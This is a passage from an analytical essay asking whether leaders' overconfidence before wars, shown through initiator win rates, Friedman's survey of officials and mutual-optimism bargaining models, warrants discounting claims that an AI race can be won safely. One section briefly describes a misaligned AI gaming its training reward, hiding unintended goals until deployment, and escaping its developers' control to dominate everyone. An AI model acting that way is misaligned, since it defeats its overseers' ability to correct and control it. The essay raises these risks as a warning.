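# How an AI Development Race Differs from a War, and What Overconfidence Before Wars Can Show About It

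## What is being inferred from wars, and about which AI claims?

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI first. The best-known race is between American and Chinese companies, and the American companies also race each other. The US government has explicitly aimed to win since 2025. People who favour racing usually say or assume that the winner will also come through it safely.

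Some people distrust that assurance because of the way wars start. Leaders who start wars often expect to win, and often do not. War-initiation overconfidence is the tendency of such leaders to rate their chance of success higher than the facts warrant. The argument from war to AI then goes as follows:

1. Leaders who start wars overrate their chances.
2. An AI race resembles a war in the relevant ways.
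3. So confident claims about winning an AI race safely deserve a discount.

The discount in step 3 corrects for the speaker's likely error. Suppose an official puts the chance of winning safely at 90%, and people in comparable positions who said 90% turned out right only 60% of the time (both figures are invented). These people are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often they turn out to be right. A listener who knows nothing else should move from 90% towards 60%. This correction doesn't show that the official is wrong. Good technical evidence about a particular AI system could outweigh it, and someone who accepts 60% might still prefer racing to letting a rival lead.

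Step 1 depends on evidence, chiefly the win rates of states that start wars and a survey of how well security officials judge probabilities. Step 2 is harder to assess because wars and AI races differ in many ways, most of which may not matter. The "relevant ways" are whatever makes war leaders overconfident, so Step 2 holds if the same things make leaders overconfident in an AI race.

The argument is also separate from the worry that an AI race could cause an actual war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing: a rival overtakes you, the race triggers a war, or humans lose control of the AI. A war triggered by the race would be an ordinary case for step 1. The inference from wars concerns people who expect to avoid the other two dangers.

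### The language of victory

Officials in Washington talk about AI as something to win. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, has the title "Winning the Race", and the three officials who signed its introduction call it "our roadmap to victory". In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down, as the head of the AI company Anthropic had urged the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In a January 2026 memorandum to senior leaders at the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed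 wins" (Department of War, 2026).

War vocabulary alone gives little support to step 2. American presidents have also declared wars on poverty and drugs, but people don't judge welfare programmes by how often invasions succeed. Hegseth's memorandum gives more support than the slogans because it instructs officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". An official who obeys will think about a month's delay for testing much as a wartime commander thinks about a month's delay before an attack.

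So governments can partly create the resemblance to war by acting on it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe a loop in which each country's spending on AI looks aggressive to the other, which then spends more, and both take the extra spending as proof that the race was real. Even so, a wartime mood would reproduce at most some of the causes of war leaders' overconfidence, and could not reproduce others, such as an enemy who hides his troops.

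### Three claims inside one

"We can win the race safely" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The rival claim is "we will get there before our competitor". Trump made a version of it in January 2026, when he said of AI, "We're leading China by a lot." Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated the statement half true for the fact-checking site PolitiFact: the United States had a commanding lead in AI chips, but experts put its lead in AI models at a few months. (Being ahead in January is of course weaker than a forecast of being first at the end.)

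The advantage claim is that "getting there first will give us a large and lasting advantage". According to the White House, the side with the biggest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes a much stronger claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bessent's remark expresses fear about how much is at stake and doesn't predict who will win, so the record of leaders overrating their chances of victory is less directly relevant to it. The closest parallel in war would be a leader who wins but gains less from victory than he had hoped.

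The control claim is "we will keep control of the AI systems we build". It would be false if developers built a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something other than what they intended. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which they reward behaviour they like. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn it. Even when a system behaves well in training, many different goals would produce the same behaviour, so developers may learn which goal it acquired only when it meets conditions that training did not cover. A misaligned system could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by using up resources they need.

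Trump came close to a pure control claim in a post the day after his remarks to reporters. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". But power over companies is different from control of AI systems, because a company could obey every order the president gave and still not know what goal its system had acquired.

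Hegseth allows that alignment may be imperfect but thinks delay is worse, so he isn't making a control claim, although his position is easy to mistake for one. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes another Pentagon strategy that ranks these risks the same way and includes running language models on warships. Someone could heavily discount the control claim and still agree with Hegseth if they believed that falling behind would be harmful enough, and that belief depends largely on the advantage claim.

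Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends extra computation on a problem before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. OpenAI was first, but its advantage on that technique was brief. Arbel and Tokson use the case to argue that AI knowledge leaks, and that a leader's success shows competitors which approach to pursue. They concede that leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because factories and manufacturing know-how are harder to copy than ideas. An AI that could improve itself might also keep widening its owner's lead, though they doubt that the gains would grow fast enough to prevent competitors from catching up. The advantage claim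 could therefore be false for one AI technology and true for another.

Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the rival claim is true but the control claim is false. The first state to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might come to dominate all other states, but if the system escaped its control, the system could end up dominating everyone, including that state. The rival claim can also be false while the control claim is true, as when a company comes second but its system does what its developers intended.

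Politicians often combine the claims. ABC News reports Trump as saying that winning would help to address the risks of AI, which makes control a consequence of beating China. This is partly plausible, since a developer with a long lead has time to stop and test. But Arbel and Tokson argue that in practice racing makes control harder, because it rewards developers for speed and gives them an excuse to neglect safeguards. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, treated the two claims separately that same weekend. He wanted to keep the American lead and also to have guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away".

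The chance that all three claims are true is the chance of winning the race, times the chance of a lasting advantage given a win, times the chance of keeping control given both. If each factor is, for illustration, 80%, the product is about 51%, so someone who is fairly sure of each claim should consider all three together close to a coin toss. The last factor may be lower than the others, because a developer that moved fast enough to win may be less likely to keep control than one in no hurry. If it is 60%, the product drops to about 38%. Any discount based on the record of wars would apply to each factor separately, and its size could differ from one factor to another.

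### Four causes of overconfidence

Whether the record of wars carries over to AI depends on why war leaders are overconfident. There are four main candidates.

- Wishful judgement means rating an outcome as likelier because one wants it or thinks well of oneself. Mussolini, stung that Hitler had sent troops into Romania without consulting him, invaded Greece in October 1940 expecting little resistance, and within a month the Greeks had driven his army back into Albania.
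- Selection is the effect by which those who act are those whose estimates happened to be highest, so that their estimates are too high on average. Argentine governments had claimed the Falkland Islands since the nineteenth century, and the one that finally invaded, in 1982, was one that did not expect Britain to fight for them.
- Concealment is an opponent's hiding or misstating its strength, which makes it hard to judge. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 reckoning with about 200 enemy divisions, and by August its army chief of staff, Franz Halder, was noting in his diary that it had already counted 360.
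- Slow correction is the absence of early, clear evidence that would show a confident actor to be wrong. Germany's plan to defeat France in about six weeks had its first real test in August 1914, and when it failed at the Marne in September the war was already under way.

Selection is the least intuitive of these, because it doesn't require leaders to be vain or foolish. Imagine ten governments, each with a true 50% chance of winning the war it is considering. Their honest estimates are right on average, but some are too low and others too high. Only the governments that put their chances at 70% or more attack. They expect to win at least 70% of their wars but win about half. A historian who studies only the wars that took place will find overconfident leaders, even though the ten governments as a group were unbiased.

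The causes also work together. Concealment could lead a leader to overrate or underrate an enemy, since an enemy can bluff as well as hide its strength. But leaders who underrate the enemy are more likely to attack, so selection means that the leaders who start wars have mostly erred in that direction. Slow correction then preserves a leader's initial error until it is hard to back out, though it creates no bias of its own.

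### When a difference counts

A difference between a war and an AI race weakens the inference if it removes or reduces one of the four causes, and strengthens it if it makes a cause at least as strong as in war. Equal strength is enough because step 2 requires only that the race resemble a war in the relevant ways. The causes may matter differently for each of the three claims, so one difference can, for example, weaken the inference for the rival claim and strengthen it for the control claim.

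A difference that only raises the stakes doesn't change the inference from wars, because that inference is about how likely success is. The listener who has marked a 90% claim down towards 60% might reasonably go ahead if failure would mean losing a province, but not if it would kill everyone. The estimate is the same in both cases. So the possibility that AI could cause human extinction is a very strong reason for caution, but on its own it is no reason to think that the people building AI are overconfident. Stakes can still matter indirectly. A leader with a great deal to gain may want more badly to believe in success, and the difference then counts as an increase in wishful judgement.

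Four differences need to go through this test:

1. A war has an opposing army that fights to stop the attacker, and an AI race does not.
2. In an AI race the danger comes partly from the AI systems themselves.
3. Those who lose an AI race may share in the gains.
4. Nobody surrenders in an AI race, and if Arbel and Tokson are right it has no finish line either.

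## How good is the evidence that leaders who start wars are overconfident?

The direct way to check step 1 would be to list many wars with the chance of victory the attacking leader had in mind for each, then count how often the leaders who thought 70% actually won. Nobody has such a list, because leaders seldom put numbers on their chances and governments keep the most important estimates secret. Researchers have therefore studied outcomes and estimates separately. Some have counted how often states win the wars they start, and others have collected estimates from people in games and surveys rather than in real wars.

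### Who wins the wars they start

*Is War Rational?*, a 2005 draft by Lindley and Schildkraut, examines the 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. The states that started these wars won 55% of them. They won 43% of the 47 wars since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945. The percentages are averages of two databases, which sometimes record different outcomes for the same war.

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other |
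|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (also in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has come to dominate decisions for war. The table supports that conclusion less strongly than the headline figures do. Between the first row and the last, the win rate fell by 40 points, but the loss rate rose by only 19. The other 21 points were draws and unclear outcomes. If you leave those out, initiators won about 46% of the decided wars since 1945. That is still a poor result for people who chose when to fight, but it is some way from losing two wars in three. A draw can also be a bad disappointment. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, fought for eight years and ended up roughly where it began. The evidence is further limited by the sample of only 23 wars. If these were a random sample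 of all the wars that might have happened, the underlying win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to one in two.

The figures also depend on who counts as the initiator. Lindley and Schildkraut chose the state that wanted to change the status quo, and looked at who attacked first only when that rule gave no clear answer. They needed a rule because the two databases list different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars, as their *Technical Appendix for "Is War Rational?"* reports. One database lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it counts the first military action of any kind. The status quo rule avoids that absurd result but makes Egypt, Jordan and Syria the initiators of the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel struck first and won. This is awkward for a study of overconfidence, because it was Israel's leaders who decided to attack, and they judged their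 chances well.

The win rate since 1900 ranges from 38% to 53%, depending on the rule used. Lindley and Schildkraut print their data war by war, so the 23 wars since 1945 can be rescored by who made the first large attack. On that scoring, with outcomes taken from one of the databases, the attackers won nine wars, lost eight and drew six.

An older study found the opposite trend. Wang and Ray, whose 1994 study Lindley and Schildkraut discuss, looked at about a hundred wars involving great powers since 1495. Initiators won 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% of them in the five successive centuries, the last ending in 1991. The two studies agree almost exactly about the nineteenth century (73% and 74%), so their disagreement about the trend comes entirely from the twentieth, for which Lindley and Schildkraut report 43% and Wang and Ray report 67%.

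Most of that gap probably comes from which wars the studies included. Many of the wars since 1945 were between smaller states, such as El Salvador and Honduras or Uganda and Tanzania, and a study of great powers leaves these out. Great powers' greater strength can't fully explain why they win more, since Lindley and Schildkraut found that initiators with at least three times their target's resources won around 80% of their wars up to 1900 but only 42% since 1945. Differences in how researchers code wars matter too. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita counted 72% wins for initiators between 1815 and 1974, while Lindley and Schildkraut's data for the same years give 58.5%. It therefore seems safer to claim that modern initiators win about half of their wars or fewer than to claim that they are getting steadily worse at choosing them. Even the safer claim applies to wars in general, not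 to those of great powers.

The data weakly suggest that leaders may misjudge who will come to the target's aid, even when they judge the target's own strength correctly. In 17 of the 79 wars, at least one more state joined after the first day. Initiators won 37% of those wars and about 62% of the others. Among the strongest initiators, the figures were 25% and 72%, though the 25% is based on only eight wars.

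Win rates also vary with who is deciding. Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, found that democracies were more likely than other states to win the wars they started. One explanation is that leaders whom voters can remove pick wars more carefully. States also seem to react to their own results. Nevin (1996), in *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences*, found that individual states started more wars after a run of wins and fewer after a run of losses. Lindley and Schildkraut, however, argue that states overall keep starting wars at the same rate although the odds have worsened. Both can be true, because when some states hold back after losses, others that haven't lost recently may still start wars. A state with only a few wars to learn from could also mistake lucky victories for well-judged ones.

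### Why a lost war doesn't prove a bad estimate

Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, and they treat each defeat as a miscalculation. That inference is unsafe for any single war, because a general who correctly gives himself a 70% chance of winning will still lose three times in ten. They reply that luck should not favour defenders over attackers, and that it could hardly explain a large decline in attackers' success. This seems right as far as it goes, since luck should mostly even out over dozens of wars.

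Limited aims don't even out in the same way. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in October 1973, and many historians think he knew he could not win militarily. He hoped a war would create enough international pressure for him to bargain back the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. Egypt did recover the Sinai peninsula by treaty, but one database records the war as a defeat for the initiators and the other as a stalemate. Lindley and Schildkraut answer that Sadat would have preferred to take the land by winning. No doubt he would have, but whether he was overconfident depends on what he expected, not on what he preferred. If he expected to do badly in the fighting and well in the diplomacy, his estimate was good.

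Sadat's case may not be rare. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow argues from a set of wars since 1648 that rising and leading powers have gone to war for standing far more often than for security or material gain. A state that fights to show it will not be pushed around can get some of what it wants from a war it doesn't win.

Leaders may also accept poor odds because waiting looks worse. Suppose a leader values victory at G, defeat at −L and waiting at −S, perhaps because the enemy is growing stronger. If p is the chance of victory, attacking is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is greater than (L − S)/(G + L). With G = 100, L = 50 and S = 20, that threshold is 30/150, or 20%. A leader with those stakes who accurately put his chances at 33% would be right to attack, even though he would probably lose. By the best available estimate, nearly three in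 ten of the 79 wars were preventive or pre-emptive, meaning that the attacker was trying to forestall a threat. Historians still disagree about whether Japan's leaders reasoned this way before Pearl Harbor or were driven by militarism.

A win rate of 33% shows overconfidence only if the leaders expected, on average, to win more often than that. It would be surprising if most of them didn't, but win rates don't measure what leaders expected. Lindley and Schildkraut treat a 50% win rate as inconclusive and a rate of one third as a sign of miscalculation, though they grant that such thresholds are "in the eye of the beholder".

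### Confident players and confident states

In an experiment, researchers can observe both a person's estimate of their chances and the decision that person makes. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) discuss a wargame that several of them ran in 2006, in which people played political leaders with a dispute to resolve. The men overrated their chances of success but the women did not, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This is the most direct evidence of a link between overconfidence and starting a fight. The link is still a correlation, because the researchers measured the players' overconfidence but did not manipulate it. They also worried that people in a competitive game might have been trying to win rather than choosing the policy they thought best.

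Their next experiment addressed that worry but had a drawback of its own. They asked 130 men at a Californian university, mostly students, to respond as US president to three invented crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each crisis the men chose to concede, negotiate or use force, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. The men negotiated in 56% of cases, used force in 34% and conceded in 10%. Those who chose more aggressive options tended to be more confident, but the correlation was only 0.19 (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). This means roughly that, of two men who differed in both respects, the more confident one would also be the more aggressive about six times in ten. The correlation was close to zero in the hijacking, and also among Republicans and among Democrats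 taken separately.

The experiment could not measure *over*confidence, because nobody knows whether storming the invented airliner would have worked. A man who gave it 9 out of 10 can't be shown to have been wrong. The experiment also doesn't show whether confidence makes people aggressive or whether people sensibly choose force only when they are fairly sure it will work. Johnson and colleagues argue against the second explanation, partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats even when both had chosen the same option, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

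One objection to the idea that war leaders are chronically overconfident is that states that kept overrating themselves should have lost their wars and disappeared. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) tested this in *Fortune Favours the Bold* with a computer simulation. They divided a grid of 900 provinces among 50 states and gave each state a confidence factor. A state with a factor of 1.5 and 10 units of resources acts as though it had 15, so it will attack a stronger neighbour that has 12. At the start, the typical state judges its own strength correctly. In each round, states collect resources from their provinces, and each attacks the neighbour it has the highest estimated chance of beating, if that estimate is above 50%. Actual resources determine the odds of winning, and the winner takes a province.

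Overconfident states came to dominate in this model, even though the only extra wars they fought were against stronger opponents. As long as fighting used up no resources, the typical surviving state overrated its own resources in every combination of settings that Johnson and colleagues tried, by about 60% on average. Moderate overconfidence did better than extreme overconfidence.

They give three reasons why overconfident states can do well. First, these states fight more often, so although many of them are destroyed, a few win several times in a row, grow large and become hard to stop. Second, they tend to attack weak states that other neighbours are attacking in the same round, and a victim that has to split its forces is easier to beat. Third, when states attack only with a big advantage, those that judge their own strength accurately pass up some wars they would probably have won, while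 those that exaggerate their strength go ahead and fight them.

The advantage shrinks as fighting uses up more resources. It also reverses if states are willing to attack at worse than even odds, because overconfident states then take on hopeless wars and underconfident ones do best. Johnson and colleagues think overconfidence probably no longer helps states in modern wars.

The simulation is not evidence that real leaders are overconfident, because Johnson and colleagues built the overconfidence into it. It does answer the objection that competition would have eliminated overconfident leaders. It also shows that boldness can succeed even when a bold leader's estimates are wrong. A conqueror that ends up with most of the grid still thinks it is stronger than it is, so its estimate of its odds in the next war would be unreliable.

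### Two thousand officials and sixty thousand judgements

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) contains by far the largest public collection of estimates from national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three quarters were serving in the armed forces, many at around the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians. They don't decide whether to start wars, but they advise those who do. Nearly everyone he asked took part, which is unusual for a survey of officials.

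Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman could check the resulting 63,130 judgements against the facts.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements that they rated 90% likely were true 57% or 58% of the time (he gives both figures). Statements rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time, and those rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. When officials were completely certain, giving either 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, with little difference between soldiers and civilians, men and women, or Americans and non-Americans.

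Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. Somebody who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. If 57% of such statements are true, a person who always says 90% will average about 0.35, and one who always says 57% will average about 0.25. A person who knows nothing and answers 50% to everything also scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They knew a fair amount, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them.

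The officials were also more prone to believe false things than to disbelieve true ones. They were off by 33 points on statements they rated 90% likely, but by only 22 points on those they rated 10% likely, which turned out to be true 32% of the time. To check whether his wording had caused this, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Officials tended to think a statement was likelier when they were asked about it than when they were asked about its opposite. Friedman suggests this may help explain mutual optimism,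 in which both sides expect to do well in a war.

The most hopeful result is that a short training text improved officials' scores. Before the survey, Friedman showed a random 689 of the officials a two-minute text explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident and would have scored better with less certainty. These officials averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who didn't see it, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. But this closed only about 40% of the gap to 0.25, so the trained officials still did worse, on average, than if they had answered 50% throughout. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

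Officials were also overconfident when they used words, which they normally use instead of percentages. In one part of the survey they answered in the standard vocabulary of US intelligence, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Words can also be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners thought the chance of success was about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. Kennedy came away overconfident, even though the planners' private estimate may have been reasonable.

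Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision, which is the survey's main weakness. He takes the results as a measure of intuition, which he thinks still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders sometimes do little analysis. He cites the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq in 2003 on the untested assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein was gone.

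### Analysts who were not confident enough

Forecasts that people make in their actual work can be underconfident instead. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were well calibrated, and their errors were mostly *under*confident, so that things they called likely happened more often than their wording implied. One explanation, from an article on the study in Policy Options, is that it is hard to be overconfident if you are right most of the time. Harder forecasts showed even more underconfidence than easy ones, the reverse of what psychologists usually find, so easy questions alone don't explain the result.

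A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of them worded in a way that could be turned into numbers. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that this was mainly because the topics were easy. American results are more mixed. According to Friedman, one study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates found considerable overconfidence at first and improvement later, and another, of 99 forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

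I think the most likely explanation for the contrast with Friedman's survey is how people arrived at their answers, though no study has tested this directly.

The Canadian analysts wrote their forecasts over days or weeks, for readers who would hold them to account, and colleagues reviewed the drafts. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting. A leader who decides on war after long staff work may resemble the analysts, while one who trusts his instincts may resemble the officials. Someone who makes a confident claim about AI may also resemble either group, depending on how they arrived at it.

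### Overconfidence without an enemy

Most of Friedman's questions were about facts, and none involved an opponent who was hiding troops or had to be outwitted, so concealment can't explain the overconfidence he found. Selection of the most hopeful can't explain it either, because each official answered every question. Slow correction may have contributed earlier in the officials' careers, since every group told Friedman that feedback on their judgements was new to them.

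Wishful judgement fits the survey results only in part. Few officials can have wanted Boko Haram to have killed more people than ISIS, so if they were flattering themselves, it was about how much they knew. The survey therefore supports the part of wishful judgement that comes from thinking well of oneself, but provides little evidence about the part that comes from wanting an outcome.

Medicine offers a better comparison for the effect of wanting to succeed. Doctors who lead clinical trials have no enemy, but they badly want their trials to succeed. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, such doctors gave their own trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the main result, and 43.3% of the trials achieved it. They gave a 78.8% chance of recruiting enough patients, and 42.7% did. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing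 on time, and 13.4% did. Selection could explain some of this, because doctors start the trials they have most hope for. Selection is a less obvious explanation for such large errors about their own schedules.

People can clearly be overconfident without a war, so the absence of an opposing army would not by itself make AI racers trustworthy. Friedman found that the officials he surveyed were about as overconfident as members of the public who had taken the same survey online. If overconfidence is that common, it also affects people who say there is a 90% chance that an AI race will end in disaster. Being especially sceptical of those who favour racing requires a further reason, such as a stake in the outcome or a process that selects the most hopeful people.

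Not everyone is overconfident. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links this to the frequent feedback they get. They learn the next day whether it rained, whereas few leaders start enough wars to get comparable feedback.

### Discounting a stated 90%

Suppose a security official says there is a 90% chance that developers will keep control of the AI systems they build. A listener who knows nothing else, and who treats the official like the people in Friedman's survey, should replace 90% with 57%. This more than quadruples the estimated chance of losing control, from 10% to 43%.

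This assumes that the official resembles those Friedman surveyed. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the official is instead well calibrated, so that 90% means 90%, the answer is halfway between the two figures, or about 74%. Evidence of careful analysis, or a good record on similar questions, would justify an estimate closer to 90%.

It also assumes that the stated number is the official's actual estimate. Friedman's curve can't correct for an official who says 90% only to reassure the public or impress a rival.

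The least visible assumption is about how often claims of this kind are true. In Friedman's paired questions, one version was always true and the other false, so an official who got a version at random had an even chance of seeing a true statement. If we assume the same starting chance for the whole survey, hearing "90%" moves the odds from 1 to 1 up to 57 to 43, which multiplies them by about 1.3. The same multiplication would raise a starting chance of 20% to about 25%, and one of 80% to about 84%. For a claim about NATO budgets, a listener could estimate the starting chance by looking up similar claims and counting how many were true. Nobody has a comparable set of cases in which developers tried to keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves, so the starting chance for the control claim has to come from technical arguments about AI.

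## Does joining a race show overconfidence, as starting a war is said to?

Joining an AI race may be weaker evidence of overconfidence than starting a war. When two governments choose to fight over the same territory, people often infer that at least one has misjudged its chances. Similarly, a company that joins an AI race presumably thinks it can win and keep control of what it builds. But actions reveal beliefs only if people with accurate beliefs would have acted differently. Some leaders with accurate beliefs start wars, and many more developers with accurate beliefs could join a race.

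### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, and both know this before it starts. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they don't agree on a settlement instead of fighting. He imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

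Two players can still make a deal when one is stronger. If one player had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so both would do better by settling on $70 and $30. Saying that a state attacked because it was stronger, or because it expected to gain more than it lost, therefore doesn't fully explain the attack, since the weaker state should have offered enough to prevent it.

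Fearon sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases are important. When leaders do take those losses into account, the best-known explanation for war is mutual optimism.

### When two hopeful sides can't agree

Give the disputed territory a value of 1. State A thinks its chance of winning a war is p, and a war would cost it c_A. It will refuse any share smaller than p − c_A, because it expects to get that much by fighting. State B thinks its own chance is r and will refuse any share smaller than r − c_B. They can settle only if these two minimum demands fit inside the territory, so no deal exists when

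p + r > 1 + c_A + c_B.

Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war and expects to lose 0.1 from the fighting, whether or not it wins. Each insists on at least 0.6, but there is only 1 to share. If each thinks its chance is 55%, each insists on 0.45, which leaves 0.1 to bargain about. They are still too optimistic, because their chances can't add up to 110%, but their combined losses from fighting (0.2) are larger than their combined error (0.1). The break-even point is 60% each, where their demands add up to exactly 1.

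This lets us infer what the two sides believed from the fact that they fought. Leaving draws aside, their true chances of winning add up to 1, so if mutual optimism caused the war, their combined estimates were too high by more than c_A + c_B. The more costly they expected the war to be, the larger their combined error must have been.

The inference doesn't show which side was wrong. In February 1904, when Japan's leaders decided to attack Russia, their army chief of staff put the chance of success at 50% if they attacked at once. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win any war, and had therefore refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Fearon uses the case as an example of estimates that add up to more than 1. Japan, which had started the war after judging its chances soberly, won it against an overconfident Russia.

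Russia and Japan could have avoided the war by comparing what they knew, since Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it boasted about the quality of its troops, because any state in Japan's position would do the same. Fearon calls this an incentive to misrepresent, and it can also make true warnings useless. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

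### Can two rational sides both be optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey, who made the idea of mutual optimism famous, attributed this optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". If he is right, each war that starts with mutual optimism is evidence of wishful judgement. Fearon prefers the explanation that each side reasons well from different secret information. But a rational leader should also learn something from the enemy's willingness to fight.

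*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses a dice game to show how far this can go. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4. On its own, that is a good roll, because it beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to two. But Bob would refuse to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie, so she should refuse. Bob can reason the same way, so neither will play with less than a 5. But then a 5 can at best tie, so they should play only with a 6. Two players with 6s would pay the fee for a certain tie, so they never play, whatever they roll.

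States with secrets about their armies are in a similar position. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states if war requires both sides to agree to fight. They show that this also holds when states reason poorly in some ways, such as taking their own information at face value.

One objection is that war doesn't require both sides to agree. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, point out that Fey and Ramsay let either state impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, a satisfied state makes an offer to a dissatisfied one, which can accept it or go to war. The satisfied state doesn't know how strong its opponent is, so it has to choose between a generous offer that guarantees peace and a smaller one that risks war.

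For example, suppose a strong opponent would win a war 75% of the time and a weak one 25% of the time, the two are equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong opponent will accept as little as 0.65 of the territory, and a weak one as little as 0.15. If the satisfied state offers 0.65, it always gets peace and keeps 0.35. If it offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 when the opponent is weak and fights a war worth 0.15 to it when the opponent is strong, for an average of 0.5. The lower offer is therefore better for it on average, even though it leads to war half the time.

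Every state in this example is well calibrated. The satisfied state puts its chance of winning a war at 50%, which is right on average across strong and weak opponents. The strong opponent puts its own chance at 75%, which is also right. Their estimates add up to 1.25, which is more than 1.2, so no deal is possible. But the satisfied state ends up fighting only strong opponents, so it wins only 25% of its wars. Concealment and selection make it look overconfident, although it made a sensible bet. The strong opponent, which is the state that attacks, wins 75% of the wars, as it expected.

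In their rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) object that only one state in this model has any secret information, so only that state can properly be called optimistic. They also drop their assumption that both sides must agree to fight. If either side can start a war, they argue, one side that may be optimistic is enough to create a risk of war, whether or not the other is optimistic too. They compare war to the light in an office that two students share. The light may often be on when both are there, but either could have switched it on alone.

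Much of this dispute is about how to define "mutual optimism". In Slantchev and Tarar's model, states can end up at war without any biased leader, so the outbreak of war doesn't by itself show overconfidence. The point about a single optimist also fits AI development better than it fits war.

### War without any optimism

Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that states can fight even when they agree about everything, because nobody can hold a state to its promises. This becomes dangerous when power is shifting quickly.

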